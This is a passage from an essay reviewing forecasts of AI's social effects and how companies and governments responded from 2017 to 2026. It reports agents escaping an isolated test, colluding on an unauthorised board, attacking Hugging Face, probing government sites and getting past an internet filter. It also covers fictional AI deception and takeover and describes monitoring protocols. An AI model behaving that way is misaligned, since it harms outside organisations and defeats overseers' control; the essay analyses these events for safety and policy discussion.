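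Hanson, the economist who debated rapid self-improvement with Yudkowsky, imagines a different workforce in *The Age of Em* (2016). Engineers scan the brains of particular people and run them as software. Each copy, or *em*, thinks and feels much as the original person did, and an employer can make thousands of copies of a good lawyer and run them at high speed. As Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues summarise it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), competition produces a population of mostly short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people, and these copies work too fast for anyone with an ordinary brain to compete.

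Hanson expects the em economy to double in size every month or so. Ordinary people can't earn a living in it, but some own shares. An investment that kept pace by doubling every month would turn $1,000 into about $4 million in a year. Somebody with no savings, and no relative or government willing to help, could starve. People's fates therefore depend on what they own at the start and on whether the ems respect their property. Hanson thinks the ems mostly will, because they will need the same courts and contracts to protect their own.

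There is some historical reason for doubt. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocratic families kept their houses and a good deal of money, so the example is better evidence that owners would lose influence than that they would starve.

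Because ems are human minds, Hanson can use ordinary economics and psychology to describe their society in great detail. We can learn little from those details about machines with inhuman aims. His argument about wages applies much more widely, since any machine that does a job for less than the cost of feeding a person could push wages below what people need to live.

### A war over whether to build them

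De Garis predicts that people will fight one another over the machines. In the 2001 version of his book, he asked readers to imagine that in about ten years millions of people would own cleaning robots, teaching machines, babysitters and artificial companions that talk quite well. Owners would replace them every few years, as they do computers, and notice that each model was more intelligent than the last. They would start to ask how intelligent the robots could become and whether somebody should set a limit.

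Brooks expects lesser machines much like these household robots to prepare people for superintelligence, but de Garis forecasts that the robots will divide people. The *Cosmists* want to build godlike machines, which he calls artilects, and pursue this almost as a religion. The *Terrans* want to stop them, because the machines might come to see people as pests. The *Cyborgs* want to become artilects by adding components to their brains, and the Terrans regard them as no better than the Cosmists.

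In his later paper, de Garis describes how the argument turns into a war. Political parties form around the three positions. Somebody assassinates the head of a company that builds artificial brains, and arsonists attack robot factories. The Terrans realise they can win only if they strike before the machines become too intelligent to defeat. The Cosmists realise this too and arm themselves.

The Terrans reason that killing a few million Cosmists is better than risking the lives of billions. With a world population of 8 billion, killing 5 million people would save lives on average if it removed a risk of extermination greater than

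$$\frac{5\text{ million}}{8{,}000\text{ million}} \approx 0.06\%.$$

But de Garis expects the war to kill billions. If the Terrans knew that it would kill 3 billion, the same reasoning would justify it only if the risk from the machines were above 37.5%, and they would have a much stronger motive to negotiate. His forecast depends on them understanding the danger from the machines far better than the danger from the war.

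Politics in his forecast has new parties and a new subject but otherwise works much as it did in the twentieth century. He compares the dispute to the one between capitalism and communism, and expects the American and Chinese defence ministries to build ever more intelligent robot soldiers because neither can let the other get ahead. He also expects a world government by the middle of the century, which the Terrans seize in a coup. These two predictions are hard to reconcile, since a world government could order both ministries to stop.

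The Cold War is also an awkward precedent for his conclusion, because it ended without the United States and the Soviet Union fighting each other directly. He projects billions of deaths from a graph of war deaths that goes straight from the Second World War to the artilect war. The graph leaves out the eighty years since 1945, in which no war has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War did.

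De Garis used to end his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. The result was usually between 60/40 in favour and 60/40 against, and he concluded that so even a split would make the conflict more bitter. But people who attend a talk about artificial brains are not typical of the public. He also says that most people, like him, have mixed feelings. People who could have voted either way are unlikely to fight in a war of extermination.

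De Garis's predictions of rivalry between the United States and China and of campaigns against building the machines have held up well. Yudkowsky and Soares are Terrans by his definition. But they want governments to agree to stop, which his forecast hardly allows for.

### Many services, or one race

The engineer K. Eric Drexler doubts that anybody needs to build a single superintelligent machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he points out that AI research consists of many tasks, such as preparing data, writing code and running tests. Companies can automate these with separate programs, which he calls services. Together, the services would speed up AI research, as in Good's feedback loop, but none would need an aim beyond its own task. A service that designs proteins, for example, would receive a problem and a limit on computing time, deliver a design and stop.

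People would then have powerful AI for almost every purpose before anybody built a superintelligence with goals of its own, and could use it to defend themselves. They could also have some services check the work of others. If three checkers each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the flaw gets past all of them once in a thousand times. If they learned from the same data and always miss the same flaws, it gets past them one time in ten. Drexler's safeguard therefore requires AI systems with different weaknesses, and companies that copy one another's methods may not produce them.

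Drexler accepts that people could build AI agents with long-term goals, but thinks they could get the same benefits without them. He may be right, but companies already sell agents that work for hours without instructions. His book is more convincing as a plan for companies than as a forecast of what they will do.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which companies build agents as quickly as they can. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its models. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model is deceiving them. Somebody leaks the news, and a small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to continue.

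AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the committee continues development because it fears that China will catch up. The AI wins people's trust, gains control of a robot economy, and kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the committee slows down and goes back to a model whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a very small group holds enormous power.

*AI 2027* includes protests, lost jobs and nervous governments, but it leaves very little time for society to change. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* puts it, the story's superintelligence develops "in relative isolation in a research lab", and most of the wider social changes come shortly before it or afterwards. Even so, a political decision separates the two endings, and an institution with the authority and courage to stop OpenBrain could save everyone. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable, the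 company never realises that it has such a decision to make.

In early 2026, the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had run at about two-thirds of the story's pace. If the whole story ran at that pace, the events it places in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would take about 49 months, until the spring of 2029. Governments would gain about sixteen months, which is less time than many laws take to pass. The grade also covers only the story's opening, before AI does most of the research, so it is weak evidence about the later months, when the authors expect progress to be fastest.

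### Slow adoption and resilience

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most detailed argument that social change will keep people safe. They use "normal" to mean that AI will change the world over decades, through the decisions of people and institutions, and that people can stay in control of it without a technical breakthrough or drastic laws. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

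*AI as Normal Technology* divides technological change into four stages. *Invention* produces a new method, *innovation* turns it into a product, *adoption* is somebody's decision to use the product, and *diffusion* is its spread through society. Diffusion may require new kinds of organisation, new laws and new habits. Narayanan uses programming as an example in a set of slides with the same title. Language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Individuals then use the editor to make simple apps, and eventually people may adapt to everybody having software made just for them.

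Each stage takes time. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours because it could play against itself and lose without hurting anybody. Self-driving cars also learn from experience, but their developers needed more than two decades because each round of learning took place on real roads and had to be safe. Products that look good in tests can also fail in use. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a clue that isn't available until a doctor suspects the illness.

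Electricity also spread slowly. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first generating station. Factories gained a great deal only after their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people. Brooks makes a similar point about old factory equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor extend it to software. A company can release a program to everyone overnight, but users still need time to change how they work.

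Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's economic effects would be slow even if the methods improved very quickly. They wrote on their website, also called AI as Normal Technology, that they found it strange that interest in the essay rose after GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed people.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI partly because controlling it will become a large part of human work. Factory workers once did most of the lifting and cutting themselves, and many now monitor machines and deal with breakdowns. Similarly, more and more people will specify what AI systems should do, watch them and step in when they fail. Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses will pay for this work because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes.

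Like Whitby and Oliver, Narayanan and Kapoor separate intelligence from power, and point out that organisations don't usually hand power to a system they haven't tried out. Suppose somebody tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them. Its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anybody puts a similar machine in charge of a factory. A machine that pretended to behave would get further, but Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, because developers can detect it by examining the inside of a model and using other AI systems.

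Companies might be tempted to skip these trials to keep up with competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that American meatpackers, steamboat operators and clothing manufacturers once cut corners on safety too, until regulation penalised carelessness. In the self-driving car industry, Waymo had a strong safety culture and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit social media is a less encouraging case. It is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, so companies had less to fear and regulators were slow to act.

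They leave military AI out of the essay because much of it is secret and it needs a separate analysis. This is a serious gap in a general argument for safety. A defence ministry doesn't lose customers when its products are dangerous, and de Garis and *AI 2027* both predict that rivalry between states will cause much of the damage.

### Does slow adoption protect people?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on how fast it can improve, and that people can control it without aligning it.

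The disagreement about speed is about how much AI developers need to learn from the outside world. If each advance depends on products, customers and reorganised workplaces, society will change along with AI and people will find many faults on the way. But AI research needs few of these things, since developers can test a new training method on their own chips without waiting for a hospital to try it. So AI research may be one of the first kinds of work to speed up, while hospitals still use decades-old statistics. *AI 2027* requires only AI research to go fast at first, although its AI needs robots and factories later.

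Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deploying it, not from developing it. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against this, because it happened during an evaluation, before any customer had adopted the agents. Slow adoption did nothing to prevent the break-in, though it was not a catastrophe.

Slow adoption also does little to stop criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI to cause harm. Protection against misuse has to come from *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

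Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is computer security. When the first internet worms spread, teenagers could bring down major websites. Software companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, repairing flaws faster, and paying people to report new ones. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that search for security flaws have long worked on a scale no person could match, and anybody can download them. They have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor would like schools, hospitals and power companies to have similar help from AI, and laboratories to check orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

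But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think any of this will happen automatically. They say that badly defended hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that the American government has done little about it because resilience requires many agencies to cooperate. Brooks predicted that people would adapt as the machines improved, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor say that people could adapt if governments paid for it. In their later essay, they recommend resilience as a policy, and the public's safety depends on whether anybody carries it out.

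Some preparations for one danger would make another worse. Wide access to powerful AI helps a hospital find security flaws in its network, but would also make a superintelligence harder to contain. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that resilience is meaningless if humanity dies out and wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Kapoor and Narayanan respond to such proposals by arguing that rivals can copy the best models within months, so a ban would require governments to control more and more research. If they are right about the copying, a ban might bring only a short delay, but people who expect extinction would still want it.

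Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This prediction should eventually help settle the dispute. The experiment with donations to Save the Children doesn't refute it, because people often give to charity willingly. A fair test would have to measure whether AI can talk people into something they would later regret, which would be hard to do ethically.

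A later reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't count against the essay's argument. A better objection is that slow change can also end badly if people use the extra time to give up control.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes that objection in detail. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve people: people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and none of these systems can run without people. If AI replaces people's work and judgement, the systems will no longer need people, and people will be less able to steer them, even if no AI seeks power.

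In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of it. People do most of the work and buy most of the products, so companies make things that people want and can pay for, such as coffee. If AI does the work, workers no longer earn that money. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to replace workers with AI even if managers would prefer to keep them. AI systems are easy to copy and never tire, and employers don't owe them a minimum wage. When people expect machines to take over a skill, they stop learning it, which leaves employers little choice but to use the machines.

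People could lose influence and still get richer, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which people receive 60. If output grows by 25% a year for twenty years while people's income grows by 3% a year, output reaches about 8,700 and people's income about 108. People are then 80% richer, but their share of output has fallen from 60% to just over 1%, and most of the economy produces things for somebody or something else.

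In absolute disempowerment, people can't get what they need to live. If competition from machines raised the price of land, food and energy by 6% a year in the same example, people could buy only a little over half as much as at the start. Early signs might be misleading, because in a model the paper adapts from work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for some years as automation spreads, then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

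The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an idea going without human believers. The paper's small early example is "Sydney", the volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its outbursts, the press reported them, the reports became training data, and other companies' models could then easily imitate it. Hanson has a related worry, which he calls cultural drift. He thinks societies have lost some of the pressures that used to weed out harmful customs, and that the results could be catastrophic, though not necessarily fatal to humanity.

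Governments, too, have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator has to worry that the army will refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might not refuse. To illustrate the effect on taxes, Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it discovered its oil and has stayed one, so strong institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on its taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its ministries, courts and army, and a fully automated state would not.

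Moravec's voters use one of these systems to repair another when they tax the automated companies to pay for pensions. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of repair moves the problem elsewhere, because citizens who live on payments from the state lose their economic influence over it and the state gains influence over them. Moravec's pensioners would be safe only as long as politicians who no longer needed them kept paying.

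The authors recommend measuring the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions it makes. They also suggest taxing AI, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and giving people AI representatives to argue for their interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. Any country that protects its workers and officials from replacement may fall behind one that doesn't, so their case depends heavily on competition between states. It would be weaker if the few leading AI countries reached an agreement and kept to it.

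*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises the paper and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, saying that such scenarios assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is questionable, because workers who lose their wages also stop buying things, and in the early years they can still vote, strike and riot. A deep recession or an angry election could halt the process. An interruption might also be violent, as de Garis expects. Gradual disempowerment can happen only if people lose the means to stop it before most of them have a strong reason to try, which is more likely if wages rise in the early years.

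Humanity could lose its influence without going extinct, but Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is a plausible result, since keeping billions of people alive takes a lot of land and energy. They quote a much bolder estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually hands control to AI and dies out as a result, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. This is a personal judgement rather than the output of a model, and the dates leave very little time for a gradual process.

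Gregory Stock, a biophysicist, describes an extreme form of dependence on AI in his 2026 book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*. In an extract, *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (Stock, 2026), he imagines an AI that wants people to build it power stations and chip factories, mine rare earths for it and connect it to their weapons. He points out that people are already doing these things. If the AI later wanted to be rid of them, it could wait a hundred years while they let it run their vehicles, trade, factories and kitchens. Then it would switch itself off, and people who had forgotten how to manage without it would die.

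Stock doesn't believe in such doomsday scenarios and offers this one as a challenge to the reader. A machine that switched itself off would give up every goal that required it to keep running, so it would need some way of starting again, which Stock could easily add. The dependence is more believable than the machine's motive, and after a century of it, an accidental failure could do the same harm as a deliberate one.

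### When social change protects people

| Forecast | What changes in society | What happens to people | Effect of the change on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's *Robot* | Automated companies pay for everybody's pension | They live comfortably on the sidelines | Lowers it while voters control the state |
| de Garis | Politics divides over building the machines | Billions die in a war | Causes it |
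| Hanson's *The Age of Em* | Copied minds do nearly all the work | Owners grow rich and others need help | Depends on property rights |
| Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* | Many specialised services do the work of one superintelligence | They stay in charge | Lowers it if the services fail independently |
| *AI 2027* | Governments and the public react late to a research race | They die out, or a few people rule | Decides which ending occurs |
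| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI spreads over decades and people learn to supervise it | They stay in control, with more inequality and other social harms | Lowers it if governments pay for resilience |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Economies, cultures and states stop needing people | They lose influence and may die out | Causes it |
| Stock | People depend on AI for everything | They die if it switches itself off | Causes it |

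Forecasts that include social change don't always predict less danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss of control in which nothing happens suddenly, which weakens Brooks's reassurance that the difficulties won't be sudden. Slow change gives people time to correct mistakes, but they may also get used to losing control.

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies and governments to use AI for more and more of their work. They disagree about what people will still be doing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to supervise the machines, because unsupervised machines make serious errors. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove the supervisors as soon as the machines make fewer errors than people do. Which of them is right may differ from one workplace to the next. A hospital that uses AI to find weaknesses in its computer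 network becomes harder to attack. But if it also stops training radiologists because AI reads the scans, then in twenty years it may have nobody who can tell when the AI is wrong, and no way to treat patients when it fails.

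## How society has responded to advancing AI since 2017

A hospital can use AI to defend its network, or to replace the only people who could manage without it. Nobody can tell in advance which it will do, but people's behaviour over the past nine years gives some indication. In 2017, Brooks expected people to live with a series of lesser machines and adjust to them along the way. The record since then bears on four questions:

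- Did less capable machines arrive before dangerous ones?
- Did people gain experience with them?
- Did companies and governments change what they do?
- Did people see the troubles coming?

The answers show how fast people learn and act in the years before a superintelligence exists, and Brooks's optimism depends on that. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so it is still unknown whether this experience would protect people from one.

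### The machines that came first

Less capable machines did come first, and Brooks soon had an annoying experience with one. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) recalls asking ChatGPT how to adapt an old program to a new Apple chip. Its detailed instructions relied on functions that had convincing names but did not exist. When he asked for their documentation, ChatGPT acknowledged this and apologised.

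He also describes how San Francisco's driverless taxis blocked junctions on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo, which runs most of the taxis, had programmed them to treat a dead light as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent a request to a human operator for confirmation. That had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars passed more than 7,000 dead lights, and the requests piled up while the cars waited. Three days later, Waymo said it was updating the whole fleet.

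This is the kind of adjustment Brooks had in mind. A machine caused visible trouble with an obvious cause, and the company began to correct it within days. But the correction didn't prevent Waymo's cars from causing another hours-long traffic jam on 4 July 2026, as people gathered to watch fireworks.

Machines have not become steadily nastier, contrary to Brooks's prediction that arrogant ones would come first and belligerent ones later. Microsoft's Sydney chatbot was bad-tempered in 2023, but most later chatbots have been more polite. The agents that caused the most alarm in 2026 showed no hostility. They broke into other organisations' computers while working on tasks their makers had set them, so watching for bad temper would have given no warning.

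### Wide experience, but not much of it

Hundreds of millions of people now have some experience with AI. ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, collects the figures OpenAI has published since it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

| Date | People using ChatGPT each week |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million |
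| October 2025 | 800 million |
| August 2026 | Over 1 billion |
| September to October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

By OpenAI's latest count, about one person in seven worldwide uses ChatGPT each week. Somebody who asks one question a week counts as much as somebody who uses it all day.

Businesses have been slower to adopt AI, and their use is harder to measure. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and it used to ask whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, reports that the share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10%. In November 2025, the bureau began to ask about AI in "any of its business functions". A bakery that used AI only to write job advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

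The change in wording makes a long-run comparison misleading. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 12% of companies with at least 250 employees answered yes in September 2025, and about 30% did so by February 2026. Much of that jump must come from the new wording, since growth had been slow until then. Answers to the new question can be compared with one another, and they show the share of all American businesses using AI rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. If the share kept rising by the same number of points each month, it would reach half in late 2029.

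Other surveys give very different rates of AI use by firms, so a forecaster can easily find a figure to support the claim that AI is spreading quickly or the claim that it is spreading slowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment, because large firms use it more. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI.

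Yotzov and colleagues also found that more than two-thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, but that executives averaged only an hour and a half of use a week. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected modest effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%.

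People have also gained experience mainly with chatbots. Someone who uses a chatbot learns that it can invent facts, and may learn to check its answers, but this teaches them very little about a group of agents that can run programs and reach other computers. Only a few companies had much experience with such agents before the summer of 2026.

### How Brooks judges his own predictions

Brooks made dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to review them every year until 1 January 2050. In his January 2026 scorecard, he writes that they "held up pretty well" and that he was a little too optimistic overall, though many readers had thought him very pessimistic.

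Some of Brooks's predictions were about what would not happen before a certain year. For example, he predicted that before 2028 driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the biggest American cities, and nobody would deploy a robot able to help old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. In his July 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settles seven predictions ahead of their dates. Six are of this kind, and he marks them as correct. The seventh was that companies would be flying customers to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, which he concedes was too optimistic.

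He deserves credit for grading his own predictions in public, but a prediction that something will not happen before 2028 fails only if progress is unusually fast. Machinery is slow to develop and deploy, so someone who made many such predictions about cars, robots and rockets would score well. The score is weaker evidence about software, on which the books' argument mostly depends.

His record on software is mixed. In 2018, he predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from already published research. Language models fit that prediction, although he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. He also expected companies to deploy a conversational agent with long-term memory by 2025, which he now says was too optimistic. Together with his 2017 mistake about how soon programs would understand code, this record suggests that he is much better at judging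 how long it takes to deploy a machine than what software will be able to do.

Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an essay dated 1 August 2026, explains why he still expects slow change. He thinks people confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

- A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
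- Hype can spread within months.
- Software typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely once it works, and hardware takes longer.
- A technology reshapes the world economy only after more than fifty years of use on a large scale.

One of Brooks's examples is the operating system Linux, whose development began in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. A commenter on the essay asked whether such cycles were getting shorter, perhaps to ten years for generative AI. Brooks replied that people always make the mistake of thinking "this time is different", and compared this belief to wanting to be alive when Jesus returns.

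That explains why somebody might want to believe in a shorter cycle, but it doesn't show that the cycle hasn't shortened. ChatGPT reached one person in seven in less than four years, which fits the commenter's guess better than Brooks's twenty years. Reports from the executives who see no effect on productivity fit Brooks's view of the economy. Both can be right, because a company needs years to reorganise around a chatbot that anyone can try in a minute.

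Brooks's list also omits the harm a machine can do before anyone deploys it, which turned out to matter in July 2026.

### Troubles that people did and didn't foresee

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could attack computer systems, in an environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet. Some of the test problems were deliberately unsolvable, according to *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, an article in the Russian magazine Profile. The agents used weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems to get onto the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems and reached a limited set of data and several accounts.

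METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

OpenAI had not foreseen that its agents would cooperate or that its isolation had weaknesses, and it was slow to notice either. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

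Barrat and Bostrom had foreseen this kind of trouble in outline. In their stories, a machine gets out of an isolated computer because it can pursue its goal better outside. Instrumental convergence also explains why a machine whose only goal is a good score might attack a company that has nothing to do with the test. But the stories have a single machine that hides its abilities until nobody can stop it, whereas there were many real agents, and they attacked without waiting, though they were far from unstoppable.

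Brooks was right that weaker machines would cause trouble before a superintelligence did. His claim that the difficulties would not be "sudden and unexpected" did not hold for the company with the most experience of these machines. His more cautious claim, that they would be less sudden and unexpected than many people think, is still defensible, because nobody died and Hugging Face could report what had happened.

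On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly while searching federal government websites during the summer (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). Agents found developer keys for the Department of Education's data but collected only public information. In another case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

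These are the kind of small troubles Brooks expected people to learn from, and neither agency found that the agents had reached anything secret. They also show how easily a developer can miss what its agents are doing. OpenAI disclosed some of them weeks or months after they happened, and an outside group reported the most serious one.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI responded to the break-in within weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the changes the company announced on 18 August. It had stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers until it had assessed each use. It had also paused part of the training of the latest models it meant to release for two weeks. The paused stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its largest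 planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Automated classifiers now check a model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces, and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems that examine what the model did. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

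This bears out Brooks's 2025 prediction that companies would surround language models with mechanisms to keep them "boxed in", and that the arms races would be over those mechanisms. In such a race, the mechanisms may sometimes fall behind. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter meant to block its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, had paused training of its latest models. It said that it would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

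Anthropic had weakened its own promise to pause a few months earlier. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to stop development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Although it had dropped the pledge, by the end of August the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

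So a written pledge was a poorer guide to what the company would do than an embarrassing incident. This partly supports Brooks, because companies did learn from trouble. But they chose when to stop and when to restart, and the pauses lasted only weeks. A company that waits for incidents before it acts will act too late if the next failure is too large to recover from.

### What governments changed

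The European Union has the broadest AI law. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added some after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026, more than five years after proposing the Act.

The EU has so far used its power over AI companies cautiously. In November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In an open letter, signatories including Stuart Russell urge the EU to go further if necessary, as far as fining companies and removing their models from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what the companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs staff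 who can check those claims.

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, a week after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The postponed rules wouldn't have prevented the attack, but the delay shows that institutions can adapt to pressure from business as well as to danger.

In the United States, the states have made most of the binding rules on AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on advanced models in September 2024, seven months after a state senator introduced it. A milder law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains the reason for starting with disclosure. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act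 early or leave people exposed if they wait, and making companies disclose what they know gives later lawmakers better evidence. In November 2026, California recommended safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. Companies with revenue above $500 million must also send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. That last duty addresses a real risk, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested.

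Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The audits would address the problem of companies vouching for themselves, but the first will come at least seventeen months after the break-in.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Days earlier, he had said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Members of Congress have proposed compulsory audits, incident reports and powers to shut down dangerous systems, but by late November none had become law.

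That could change, because voters punished Trump's party in the midterm elections on 3 November. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. They may have been thinking mostly about electricity bills, water and jobs, but an improving AI needs chips and power from outside, so a town that refuses a data centre still slows AI down a little.

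### How long the responses took

The delay between a problem or proposal and a working response ranges from days to years.

| Problem or proposal | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxis block junctions, December 2025 | Waymo updates its fleet | A few days |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI tightens isolation and monitoring, August 2026 | 1 month |
| New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act, June 2025 | The act takes effect, January 2027 | 19 months |
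| A California senator introduces the first bill on advanced models, February 2024 | A milder law takes effect, January 2026 | 23 months |
| The European Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | It can enforce rules on general-purpose models, August 2026 | 63 months |
| The same proposal | The first postponed high-risk duties apply, December 2027 | 79 months |

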